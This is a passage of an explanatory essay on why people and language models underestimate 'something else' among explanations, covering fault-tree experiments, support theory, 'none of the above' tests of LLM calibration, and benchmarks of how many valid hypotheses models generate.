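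Some students saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, so "all other problems" had to cover those causes too. Students who saw the full tree put 39 of the 100 cases under those three branches and another 8 under "all other problems". Students who saw the shorter tree should therefore have put about 47 cases under "all other problems", but they put 14 there.

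| Branch | Full tree | Shortened tree | Full-tree figures, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 | 43 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | 32 |
| Other engine problems | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 13 |
| The three missing branches | 39 | – | – |

The last column shows the full tree's figures with the three branches deleted and the rest scaled up to total 100. It almost matches the answers from the second group of students. On average they answered as if the missing causes did not exist, and even the small rise from 8 to 14 comes mostly from the scaling.

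Other students saw a tree that left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. They should have put 61 cases under "all other problems" but put only 23. Rescaling alone would have given 17, so this group made some allowance for missing problems, but far too little.

Professional mechanics did better, but when their tree lacked three branches, their figure for "all other problems" still rose by only about half as much as it should have. Mechanics know that ignition systems fail, but they didn't make full use of that knowledge when the diagram omitted them.

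Nobody in the study compared the estimates with repair records, so "should" here means only "to be consistent with the people who saw the full tree". Those people may also have been wrong. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a cause seemed more important when the tree presented it as two branches instead of one, so listing the ignition and starting systems may have inflated their share. But if the students with the shortened tree were right, and the remaining "other" causes account for 8 cases in 100, then the starting system, the ignition and vandalism together explain only about 6 in 100, which is hard to believe.

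### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed an explanation that covers this result and many others. On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can have different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

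s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

The important assumption concerns what happens when someone unpacks a description, that is, replaces it with a list of its parts. If A covers the more specific possibilities A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

The parts can have more support than the whole because naming them brings evidence to mind. "All other problems" doesn't name any specific problem, so it should have very little support relative to the number of cases it covers.

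In the car experiment, "all other problems" gained almost no support when it came to cover about six times as many cases. If the full-tree numbers are treated as measures of support, the three named branches left in the first shortened tree have 53 units between them, and the causes now covered by "all other problems" have 47. Students would have given the phrase 47% if it had kept all of that support. They gave it 14%, which implies a support of about 9, since 9/(53 + 9) is roughly 14%. Its support in the full tree was 8.

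Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed the main predictions. Unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability, and unpacking its alternative lowers it. If people judge three or more exclusive possibilities one at a time, the probabilities tend to add up to more than 100%. Psychologists call this subadditivity, because people give the whole a lower probability than the sum of its parts. It is stronger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. Fischhoff and colleagues asked for frequencies, so a question about the probability of a single breakdown might have produced a larger error. Subadditivity is also stronger when the evidence is compatible with several hypotheses. For example, a size-10 footprint can make each of four suspects with size-10 feet seem more likely to be guilty when a detective considers them separately.

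The theory suggests unpacking the catch-all into specific alternatives. A driver who is 90% sure that the battery is flat will probably be less sure after someone mentions the fuses, the immobiliser and the empty tank. This moves the driver's estimate in the right direction but doesn't show how far it should move. Splitting the alternatives more finely should keep raising their total probability, and at some point the driver will be giving too much probability to "something else".

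Later experiments contradicted one part of the theory, the implication that the judged probabilities of a hypothesis and its negation add up to exactly 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues (2001), in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below that, and suggested that people process the hypothesis they are asked about differently from its alternative. The answers to "How likely is it that the cause is on this list?" and "How likely is it that the cause is something else?" may therefore not add up to 100%, so it is sensible to ask both when eliciting a probability for a catch-all.

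### Why people underestimate "all other problems"

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three possible reasons for the error. The first is availability, meaning that causes missing from the tree do not come to mind. The second is ambiguity, meaning that many causes fit under more than one branch. Leaving the lights on overnight, for example, could belong under "battery" or "all other problems". Someone whose tree lacks one branch may therefore file its causes under a neighbouring one. The third is credibility, meaning that people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

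To tell these apart, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's source seemed, and separately observed how people generated causes and how they sorted them into branches. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to likelihood estimates and that ambiguity can add to it.

How much blame the participants deserve depends on which of the three explanations applies. Someone who files an ignition fault under "other engine problems" has not forgotten it. Trusting the tree can also be reasonable, since a cause's absence from a professional diagram is some evidence that the cause is rare. The error is a failure to allow for missing causes only when it results from availability, which Russo and Kolzow's results suggest is the most general explanation of the three.

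In an experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the domain were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they still did not fully adjust for the omitted branches.

### "None of the above" as an exam answer

The equivalent test for a language model is a multiple-choice question whose right answer has been replaced by "none of the above". Kadavath and colleagues ran this test in 2022 on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They replaced the last option of every question with "none of the above", which made it the right answer wherever the last option had been correct. That would be about a quarter of the questions if right answers are evenly spread across the four positions.

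Accuracy fell sharply with "none of the above" as an option. The largest model (52 billion parameters) was strongly biased against that option, and the probabilities it gave it were much worse calibrated than its earlier ones. Showing the model 20 worked examples from the same test did not help, although "none of the above" would normally have been the right answer in several of them.

The same model was well calibrated on true-or-false questions about a single proposed answer, where "false" also serves as a catch-all, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. It could apparently judge that a single answer was wrong, but had trouble rejecting several and concluding that the right one was absent. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that some of the altered questions may also have become ambiguous, though they thought the change made sense for the vast majority.

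In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from a standard medical exam collection and replaced each right answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct, and 68 of the altered questions were used in the test. Evidently, some questions still have an acceptable answer after the best one is removed, because exam questions often ask for the best of several defensible choices.

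All six models did worse on the altered questions than on the originals, even though the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length, fell from 93% to 84%. OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, fell from 96% to 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each fell by 26 to 37 percentage points.

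Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning, since the medical problem had not changed. That is plausible, but the task had changed. A vague preference for one option is enough to answer the original questions, whereas the altered ones require a model to decide that the best remaining option is not good enough, which takes an absolute standard. The reasoning models had the smallest drops, so working through the options probably helps. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 68 questions, and the 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 3 to 19 points.

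### "Insufficient information" in place of the right answer

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test and also asked the models for their confidence. They took 500 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced each right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", placed at random among the other options. Choosing this replacement counted as abstention, and any other choice counted as an error.

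The table compares the altered questions with the original ones. It shows confident errors, which are wrong answers that the model gave with more than about 80% confidence, as a share of all 500 questions.

| Model | Abstained | Mean confidence, original → altered | Confident errors, original → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19% | 81% → 69% | 3% → 19% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 91% → 86% | 18% → 43% |
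| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 90% → 87% | 25% → 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% | 99% → 100% | 50% → 76% |

(A fifth model, Llama-3-8B, reportedly abstained in 16% of cases, but its other figures are inconsistent, with more confident errors than errors.)

GPT-5 looks worse than GPT-4o at noticing a missing answer when judged by abstention, but better when judged by confidence. It abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but its confidence fell by 12 points when the right answer was removed, compared with 5 for GPT-4o. About 23% of GPT-5's errors on the altered questions were confident, compared with about 69% of GPT-4o's. Someone who ignored every answer below 80% confidence would have been misled less than half as often by GPT-5 as by GPT-4o.

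Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that confidence is largely insensitive to missing information, which describes Mistral-7B well but GPT-5 rather badly. GPT-5's confidence did respond to the change, though it was still far from calibrated, averaging 69% when only 19% of its choices were correct. A system that reports lower confidence has allowed to some extent for a missing answer, even if it still chooses a listed option.

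The new option, "insufficient information," is poorly worded. The researchers removed the correct answer but left the description of the patient unchanged. If a question describes a patient who needs only reassurance, it still gives enough information to determine the correct answer, even though that answer is no longer listed. The new option is then literally false, and a model that understands the case has a reason to reject it. The researchers could have avoided this problem by wording the option as "none of these," which would have been true.

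Both medical studies tested GPT-4o. It chose the catch-all on between 49% and 62% of Bedi and colleagues' questions, but on only 38% of Tahermazandarani and colleagues'. The difference may be partly due to wording, but also to the step-by-step reasoning and the clinician's check in Bedi and colleagues' study. Tahermazandarani and colleagues describe no such check, and if some of their altered questions still had an acceptable answer, choosing it was not an error.

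They also tested whether warnings make models more cautious. They kept all the original options and added notes to the questions. The strongest note said that the information might be insufficient and asked the model to answer cautiously if uncertain. Accuracy barely changed, and in most cases confidence barely changed either. GPT-5's confidence went from 81% to 80%. The researchers treat this as a failure to recognise uncertainty, but the warnings did not make the questions any harder. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time without a warning and 84% with the strongest one. It was already slightly underconfident, so lowering its confidence would have made its calibration worse. More caution would have improved the calibration of GPT-4o, which was overconfident throughout.

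### Wrong answers that look right

How easily a model rejects a list depends heavily on what else is on it. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot tested this in October 2026 on three decision models, which take a question and a list of choices and return a probability for each choice without writing any text. The models were TypeSafe AI's Jev, Liquid AI's Liquid d1, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions.

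Munot used three kinds of list. The first offered software tools for carrying out a user's request, and the second offered passages that might support the answer to a question. The third gave the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and offered ten articles of the human rights convention that the state might have violated. Munot then made lists with no correct choice, filling them with either random choices from elsewhere in the data or the wrong choices that normally accompanied the question.

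Without a "none of the above" option, all the probability had to go to the listed choices. The favourite choice received an average of 49–71% on the passage lists and 74–87% on the tool and legal lists. When Munot added "none of the above", the results varied widely.

| List with no correct choice | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tools | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Random passages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
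| The question's own wrong passages | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Legal articles, none violated | 37% | 7% | 17% |

*Share of lists on which the model chose "none of the above".*

The models were very good at rejecting irrelevant choices. When a tool list contained both the correct tool and a "None" option, they picked the correct tool in 67–80% of cases, so they were not choosing "None" indiscriminately. They had more trouble rejecting plausible choices, and on the legal lists they mostly failed.

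The legal lists differ from the others because Munot did not remove anything from them. They come from the 153 cases, out of 1,000, in which the court found no violation. Choosing "none of the above" here means concluding that the state acted lawfully, which may require more judgement than noticing that a passage is irrelevant. The facts of a human rights complaint also tend to fit several articles to some degree. And since the court found a violation in 85% of the cases, a model that could not tell the two groups apart would do best to predict a violation every time. Munot counts only how often "none of the above" was the top answer, so a model could give it a 30% chance in every case and never be counted as choosing it.

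In the legal cases, Liquid d1's calibration depended on whether the list included the right answer. On the 655 cases with exactly one violated article, its expected calibration error was 1 percentage point. On the 153 cases with no violated article, it could not choose "none of the above", so every answer was wrong, but its average confidence was 87%. Across both groups, it would be overconfident by about 16 percentage points.

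GPT-6 Luna Decisions could also refuse to answer, in which case it returned no probabilities. It refused 46% of the lists of random choices but only about 4% of the other lists, excluding some that Munot had filled with identical copies of one choice. Munot retried one refused request with small changes, and the model answered once the list included a fitting passage or "none of the above". That suggests the refusals were partly a form of abstention. The confidence figures exclude refusals, so they cover only the lists the model answered.

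Munot also ran a test that resembles the fault-tree study. When a list contained several correct choices, Munot removed the one to which the model gave the highest probability and sent the list again. If the model had rescaled its probabilities for the remaining choices, the next correct choice should have received a predictable share. For Jev on the legal lists, the predicted share was 72% and the actual share was 71%. Across the three models and three kinds of list, the predicted and actual shares differed by 1 to 13 points. Rescaling is appropriate here because a correct choice remained on the list. But a model that rescales in much the same way when no correct choice remains will behave like the students given the shortened tree.

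### Confidences that add up to more than 100%

When a model is asked about each option separately, its probabilities don't have to total 100%. In principle, it could then indicate that the right answer is missing by giving every option a low probability. For example, giving each of four options 10% would leave 60% for everything else.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that models err in the opposite direction. They tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU questions. They presented each question's four options one at a time as the answer and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They placed the answer either in the model's own turn of the conversation, as if the model had just said it, or in the user's message.

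Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should total at most 100%. When the answers appeared as the model's own, the confidences totalled about 198% to 315%, depending on whether the researchers read the probability of "true", asked for a percentage, or asked for a phrase such as "somewhat high". When the same answers came from the user, the confidences totalled about 135% to 243%. A total of 315% means an average confidence of 79% per option, though only 25% of the options are correct.

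This looks like the subadditivity that Tversky and Koehler described in people. The model evaluates one option at a time and groups the other three as an unspecified "not this". The causes may differ, however, because part of the excess clearly comes from who appears to have given the answer, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call ownership bias. They suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that it was confident in it. GPT-5.2 had the same bias, with confidence 8 to 22 points higher in answers presented as its own, although the researchers did not report totals for it.

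If a model's confidences in the listed options add up to more than 100%, nothing is left for "none of these". Dividing each figure by the total, as Michael and colleagues did, makes them add up to exactly 100%, which still leaves no room for a missing answer. One could also ask the model about "none of these" and rescale all the answers together, but the result would then depend on the length of the list. If a model gives 50% to everything, "none of these" ends up with 20% when there are four other options and 10% when there are nine, even if the additional options are absurd.

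Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's, a simple way to reduce the excess. Even then, the average total stayed above 100% with every way of asking.

### Test-takers expect the right answer to be there

A student who calculates 42 and then sees the options 12, 17, 23 and 31 will usually assume they made a mistake. This is sensible because exam writers nearly always include the right answer. The same reasoning applies to language models, which have been trained on a huge number of exam questions.

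Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer before it sees the options, and that answer turns out not to be among them. Assume for simplicity that the model's answer, if wrong, would never be on the list. If the list contains the right answer, the model's answer is missing only if it is wrong, which has a probability of 10%. If the list lacks the right answer, the model's answer is certain to be missing. By Bayes's theorem, its absence therefore multiplies the odds that the list lacks the right answer by 10.

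| Share of questions with no right answer listed | Probability that this list is incomplete |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 25% | 77% |

If only one exam question in a hundred lacks its right answer, a model should still be about 91% sure that the list is complete and pick whichever option seems best. In Tahermazandarani and colleagues' test, every altered question lacked its right answer, but the models answered each question separately and so could not discover this. Some of their apparent overconfidence may come from a reasonable expectation that the list is complete, which did not hold for the altered questions.

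This explanation has limits. An option such as "none of the above" or "insufficient information" is a sign that the list might be incomplete. Kadavath and colleagues gave the 52-billion-parameter model examples with direct evidence of how often "none of the above" was right, and it still underused the option. A wrong expectation would also be harmful outside an exam. A physician who asks a model to choose among three diagnoses has no answer key, and the model still applies its habits from exams.

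A fairer experiment would mix altered and unaltered questions, tell the model the proportion of each, and offer both "none of these" and "insufficient information" as answers. It would also need to report how often the model rejects a list that contains the right answer, because a model that always chose "none of these" would get a perfect score on the altered questions.

### Noticing an absence and judging what is left

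These experiments have a great advantage over the historical cases because the researcher knows exactly what is missing and how often. Their weakness is that the missing answer is usually one the reasoner knows and could look for, unlike an alternative the reasoner has never conceived of. Mechanics know about ignition systems, for example, and GPT-5 answered 83% of the original medical questions correctly, so on most of the altered ones it could probably have noticed that the answer it expected was missing.

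Researchers could separate the two situations by first asking each question without options. If a model chose "none of these" only where it had already produced the removed answer, it would merely be noticing that the answer was missing. If it also did so where its earlier answer had been wrong, it would be rejecting the remaining options on their merits. Handling unconceived alternatives takes this second ability, but the published totals combine both kinds of question. The studies also don't include the strongest chat models of late 2026, and the better results of the reasoning models in Bedi and colleagues' study suggest that newer systems may do considerably better.

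The food inspector could have rejected her list because both hypotheses fitted the five positive tests badly. Munot's models similarly rejected lists of random tools and passages. But this works only if every listed hypothesis fits badly. On the legal lists, several wrong articles fitted the facts fairly well, and the models usually chose one of them. Similarly, pangenesis explained the facts Darwin cared about most, so he had little reason to suspect that the right theory was missing.

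## Experiments in which models must propose the hypotheses themselves

A model that can tell when a list of explanations lacks the right one may still be bad at proposing explanations itself. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models get from observations to explanations, treats producing candidate explanations and choosing among them as separate stages. Deleting the right answer from a list tests only how a model chooses. Testing how well a model produces explanations is harder, because the researcher has to know which ones it could have proposed but didn't.

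### Counting the hypotheses that fit the data

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, solve this by using problems small enough for a computer to list every hypothesis that fits the data. In one kind of problem, the model has to propose causal graphs, loop-free diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. The data come from experiments that disturb one item at a time and record which others change.

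Suppose there are three genes, A, B and C, and disturbing A changes both B and C. Five graphs fit this result. A may act on B and C separately. It may act on B, which then acts on C, with or without a direct arrow from A to C. Or it may act on C, which then acts on B, with or without a direct arrow from A to B. If a second experiment shows that disturbing B changes C, two graphs are left, and they differ in whether A also acts on C directly. Disturbing C changes neither A nor B in either graph, so no experiment of this kind can distinguish between them.

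The model makes as many proposals as there are hypotheses to find, and Chen and colleagues compute three scores:

- Validity is the share of proposals that fit the data.
- Uniqueness is the share of proposals that differ from all the earlier ones.
- Recovery is the share of the fitting hypotheses that the model proposes at least once.

Recovery therefore measures hypothesis coverage. If a model makes five proposals after the first gene experiment, and four fit but two of those are identical, its validity is 80%, its uniqueness 80% and its recovery 60%.

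The benchmark has two other kinds of problem. In one, the model sees a stack of blocks from above and must say how the blocks could be arranged. In the other, it must write Boolean rules, built from "and", "or" and "not", that use whether each parent has a trait to predict whether their offspring have it. The table gives validity and then recovery for the three strongest models.

| Problem | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok-4 |
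|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs, six items | 100%, 99% | 100%, 99% | 100%, 100% |
| Causal graphs, 160 fit the data | 100%, 71% | 100%, 72% | 100%, 58% |
| Block stacks, 27 fit the data | 100%, 99% | 100%, 95% | 100%, 100% |
| Block stacks, 125 fit the data | 100%, 75% | 100%, 65% | 100%, 79% |
| Boolean rules, hardest setting | 65%, 48% | 52%, 47% | 41%, 36% |

When there were 160 graphs to find, every graph GPT-5 proposed was correct, but 29% of its proposals repeated earlier ones. GPT-5 would have scored perfectly on an ordinary test that asked for one explanation and checked it against the data. Weaker models repeated themselves much sooner. On the six-item graphs, 73% of GPT-4o's proposals fitted the data, but it found only 7% of the possible graphs.

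Chen and colleagues also tested the models on real data from biologists who had disabled six yeast genes, singly and in pairs, and recorded whether the yeast survived. GPT-5 and Grok-4 found every Boolean hypothesis that fitted the results. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 86% of them, and three other models found none. All the scores are multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven hypotheses to find.

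The Boolean results look worse than they are because HypoSpace can count "not both parents" and "either not the mother or not the father" as two hypotheses, although they predict the same thing in every case. Two yes-or-no inputs allow only 16 rules with different predictions, and a single observation leaves eight of them. In one follow-up problem, 40 expressions fit a single observation, so they made at most eight different sets of predictions. Expressions that make the same predictions may stand for different biological mechanisms, but no further data on the same traits could distinguish them. This problem affects the causal graphs and block stacks less, because each graph or stack is a different state of the world.

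All of these models date from 2024 or 2025. Newer ones would probably recover more of the same sets, though researchers can always make the sets larger.

### Why drawing more samples stops helping

As in the Good-Turing calculation, a hypothesis that a model produces with probability p on each independent draw is absent from all N draws with probability

(1 − p)^N.

A hypothesis with p = 1% has about a 37% chance of being absent from 100 draws, and one with p = 0.1% has about a 90% chance. For M fitting hypotheses with probabilities p_j, the expected recovery is

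(1/M) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_j)^N].

Suppose 100 hypotheses fit the data, and a model puts 95% of its probability on ten of them, 9.5% each. The other 90 share the remaining 5%, so each has a probability of about 0.056%. A hundred draws will almost certainly produce all ten likely hypotheses but only about five of the others, so the model recovers 15% of the total. Three hundred draws raise this to 24%, and a thousand to 48%. An even chance of finding any particular rare hypothesis requires about 1,250 draws.

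The Good-Turing estimate would not reveal the problem, because it estimates the chance that the next draw is new. After the first hundred draws, that chance is only about 5%, but 85 of the 100 hypotheses are still missing. This chance, called the missing mass, weights each hypothesis by how often the model proposes it, whereas recovery counts them all equally. And if p is zero for some hypothesis, no number of draws will produce it, as Chen and colleagues point out. Even a long run of draws would not show whether a missing hypothesis has zero probability or is just very rare.

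This argument, which Chen and colleagues offer to explain their results, can't be the whole explanation. Independent draws recover the most hypotheses when all of them are equally probable. Even then, 160 draws would recover only 63% of 160 graphs on average, because many draws repeat earlier ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did better than that. They could do so because the task also gave the model its earlier proposals, although the paper elsewhere describes the samples as independent. With their previous answers available, the models avoided many repeats but still made a lot of them.

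This may be why extra samples helped so little. On the hardest Boolean problems, Chen and colleagues let three models make three times as many proposals. Recovery rose by 2 points for Claude Opus 4 but fell by 1 for GPT-4o and by 10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More independent draws could not reduce expected recovery, so either the growing list of earlier answers hindered the models or the differences are noise. Noise is quite possible, since the standard deviations in these tests were as high as 21 points.

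### Asking for rivals and varying the request

If more draws don't help, one can try changing what each draw is likely to contain. The simplest way is to raise the model's temperature setting, which makes it choose less probable words more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recovery on the Boolean problems rose from 46% at a low temperature to 50% at a high one, and the other two models showed no consistent trend.

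Chen and colleagues had more success with varied prompts. The models were strongly biased toward short Boolean expressions, and none found any with four or five operators, so the researchers asked for expressions of one exact length at a time. Recovery rose for four of the seven models, by 9 points for GPT-4o and 8 for Claude Opus 4, and Grok-4 found 17% of the long expressions. But recovery fell by 8 points for GPT-5, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also divided the requests among lengths according to how many correct expressions each length contained, which a working scientist would not know.

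He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEAR*, tested the more natural way to ask for a rival explanation. They showed a model a few observations and asked for a rule that fitted them. They then showed the model its earlier rules and asked for another, repeating this until it had given three bad answers. An answer was bad if it would not run as a program, contradicted an observation or added nothing new. Nine models produced 50,340 hypotheses for 1,500 puzzles this way.

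GEAR counts two rules as different only if they make different predictions, which avoids the problem with HypoSpace's Boolean rules. Suppose 1, 10 and 100 all turn into 1. The rule might be to reverse the digits, to divide the number by itself, or always to answer 1. The first rule turns 12 into 21, while the other two turn it into 1. Those two differ on 0, which cannot be divided by itself.

Only about 20% of the hypotheses proposed by models of about 70 billion parameters met the basic requirement of fitting the observations. Larger models did not reliably propose more varied hypotheses than smaller ones. He and colleagues also found that existing tests, which accept only one answer, would mark about 80% of equally plausible hypotheses as wrong. If five explanations fit equally well and a model names one, its confidence is calibrated at about 20%, even if that explanation fits the data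 perfectly.

He and colleagues then used their measures as a training signal for three small open models. The trained models produced more consistent, more general and more diverse hypotheses, and did better on the standard tests. This is the most encouraging result among the remedies because the training changes which hypotheses the model tends to produce. However, the result comes from small models and artificial puzzles, and the training may do less in a field where nobody can check a hypothesis by running it.

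### Consulting several models

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking a different language model provides a second opinion, in an experiment they call the "hypothesis hivemind". They gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the full text of 102 recent papers, 50 on AI for materials science and 52 in biology. They asked each model ten times per paper to propose a new hypothesis extending it.

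The researchers turned every hypothesis into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. On the materials papers, the similarity between two hypotheses averaged 0.72 when they came from the same model and 0.64 when they came from different companies' models. On the biology papers, the averages were 0.76 and 0.69. Hypotheses about different papers had a similarity of 0.39 in materials and 0.30 in biology, so the measure can detect differences in subject.

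Bisht and colleagues also estimated how many distinct ideas a set of ten hypotheses contained, using a score that is 1 if all ten are identical and 10 if they have nothing in common.

| Ten hypotheses from | Materials papers | Biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one paper | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Ten models, one paper | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Using ten models therefore helped, but it narrowed the gap to ten unrelated topics by only about a fifth in materials science and a tenth in biology. Agreement among ten models is much weaker evidence for an explanation than agreement among ten independent investigators.

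The experiment has no human comparison, so we can't tell whether ten scientists would have differed more. The prompt also encouraged agreement, because every model read the same paper and had to propose one hypothesis that addressed a gap or open question identified in it. Showing each model the others' ideas and requesting something different might have had a much larger effect. Bisht and colleagues suspect that the convergence comes from training models to give the answers people prefer. The result fits that explanation, but testing it would require comparing models before and after such training.

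### What scientists thought of the ideas

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to judge hypotheses that models had proposed for the scientists' own research questions. A model first extracted the research question and background from each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, leaving out the paper's own hypotheses. Twenty-six models then proposed answers. Scientists received five answers to the question in their own paper, chosen to be as different from one another as possible, and rated each for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and whether they would adopt it. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

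Models that answer without extended reasoning gave very similar hypotheses. Reasoning models covered a wider range and differed from each other as well as from the simpler models. Bao and colleagues could not firmly conclude whether reasoning models were more or less varied than the human authors, so the paper's title claims too much about divergence. The result is more hopeful than the hivemind experiment, though the two are hard to compare because Bisht and colleagues ran many of their models at a low reasoning setting and supplied whole papers instead of short puzzles.

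The title's claim about negation has better support. A null hypothesis is that there is no effect, difference or relationship. Human authors rarely proposed null hypotheses, and every model, including two research systems that could search the web, proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues suggest that models learn this from a literature in which scientists seldom publish null results.

Leaving out the hypothesis of no effect is a serious omission for calibration. A model might list five ways in which a drug could improve memory and divide all its confidence among them, when the most probable answer is that the drug does nothing. The omission is also unusually easy to fix, since a researcher can add "there is no effect" to any such list without a new idea.

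The ratings are less useful as evidence about truth, because nobody tested the hypotheses. Scientists rated ideas that resembled their own as more probable and less novel. On what appears to be a nine-point scale, an increase of 0.1 in similarity to the scientist's own hypothesis went with a rating about 0.34 points higher for probability and 0.32 points lower for novelty. The scientist's hypothesis may well be a good guide to the truth, and if so, the higher probability rating is reasonable. But if a model proposed a serious alternative that the scientist had never conceived of, this method would tend to give it a low probability.

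### Discoveries that people had missed

Computers have nevertheless found things that experts overlooked for years. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a computer search for better instruments to detect gravitational waves, the tiny distortions of space that colliding black holes produce. Existing detectors split a laser beam between two long arms and compare the light that returns. The researchers set up a general grid of mirrors, beam splitters and lasers, with up to 463 adjustable numbers whose settings determined the design. Their program ran a thousand searches in parallel, using about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

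It found 50 designs that beat the planned next-generation detector in simulation, even after the researchers had optimised that detector's settings for the same task. The best design for observing the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was on average 4.1 times as sensitive, so it could detect events about 4.1 times as far away, in a volume of space nearly 70 times as large. Most of the designs the researchers examined had an unusual layout, in which two lasers feed the arms from the side and the beams meet at a beam splitter in the corner.

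Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, write that programs of this kind have discovered setups "that no human physicists could find", and that laboratories have built many of them. Krenn helped develop the programs, and "could" is too strong for the evidence, but physicists evidently had not found these setups. The researchers usually needed weeks to understand why a new setup worked.

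The side-fed detector was an unconceived possibility in the sense that nobody had thought of it, but people had defined the space that contained it. With only ten components, that space already has more than 100 million layouts. A physicist who knew this had good reason to expect that better designs existed, and could have given "something not yet on our list" a high probability. Unlike the language models in HypoSpace, the program started from random settings rather than from the ideas most common in training data, and it measured every candidate against a simulation.

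The usual method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices, a basic operation in computing, takes about n³ steps. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts how Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and how later work had reduced it to about 2.371 by 2024. The exponent can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In autumn 2026 OpenAI's models proved that it is exactly 9/4. For n = 10,000, n^(9/4) is ten times n².

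In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls often hearing colleagues express extreme confidence that the exponent was 2. He was sceptical but had no strong argument for a higher value. Experts had therefore considered a higher exponent and thought it unlikely. They did not need to have 9/4 in mind to allow for it, because every possible answer lay between 2 and about 2.371. A researcher could leave room for the truth by putting 70% on 2 and spreading the other 30% over that range. Putting 99% on 2 failed to do this, a mistake more like Ptolemy's than Darwin's.

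The route to the answer was a surprise. According to *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026), OpenAI's proof that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable used new ideas to build fast matrix multiplication from polynomial multiplication. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then turned the result into an explicit algorithm. The proof that no exponent below 9/4 is possible came in November and shocked Aaronson even more, because Aaronson had not expected proving that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than settling whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

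These successes show that AI systems can do more than repeat what experts already believe. They are weaker evidence of how often experts are wrong, because surprising results attract attention. Aaronson's post also mentions recent AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Both results were what most specialists expected.

The discoveries do not contradict the HypoSpace results either, since a system can find one excellent answer that everybody missed and still leave most of the possible answers unfound. Being able to check ideas quickly also helps a system a great deal. Bisht and colleagues doubt that current systems can do natural science on their own, but they exempt mathematics because a proof checker can reject a bad argument within seconds. In chemistry, a single attempt to make a new material may take months.

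### Coverage and confidence

A model can find few hypotheses without being overconfident. Suppose 160 causal graphs fit the data and each is equally likely to be true. GPT-5 found about 114 of them, so the truth would be on its list 71% of the time. It would be perfectly calibrated on whether its list contained the truth if it reserved 29% of its confidence for graphs it had not thought of, but overconfident by 29 points if it divided all its confidence among its own 114 graphs. Its HypoSpace recovery score would be the same in both cases.

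Recovery also weights every hypothesis equally, though few reasoners would consider them all equally likely. A scientist who thinks simple explanations are more likely could miss many complicated ones and still cover most of the probability. But a list with 99 of 100 hypotheses is of little use if the missing one has most of the probability.

No model in these experiments was asked how likely its list was to contain the truth. Chen and colleagues came closest with the problem that had 40 correct expressions. They asked three models to explain their reasoning and searched the explanations for words that showed why each model had stopped. GPT-4o wrote that it had covered the possibilities after finding nine of the 40. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped at 22 and 23, describing their lists as sufficient or the possibilities as unlimited.

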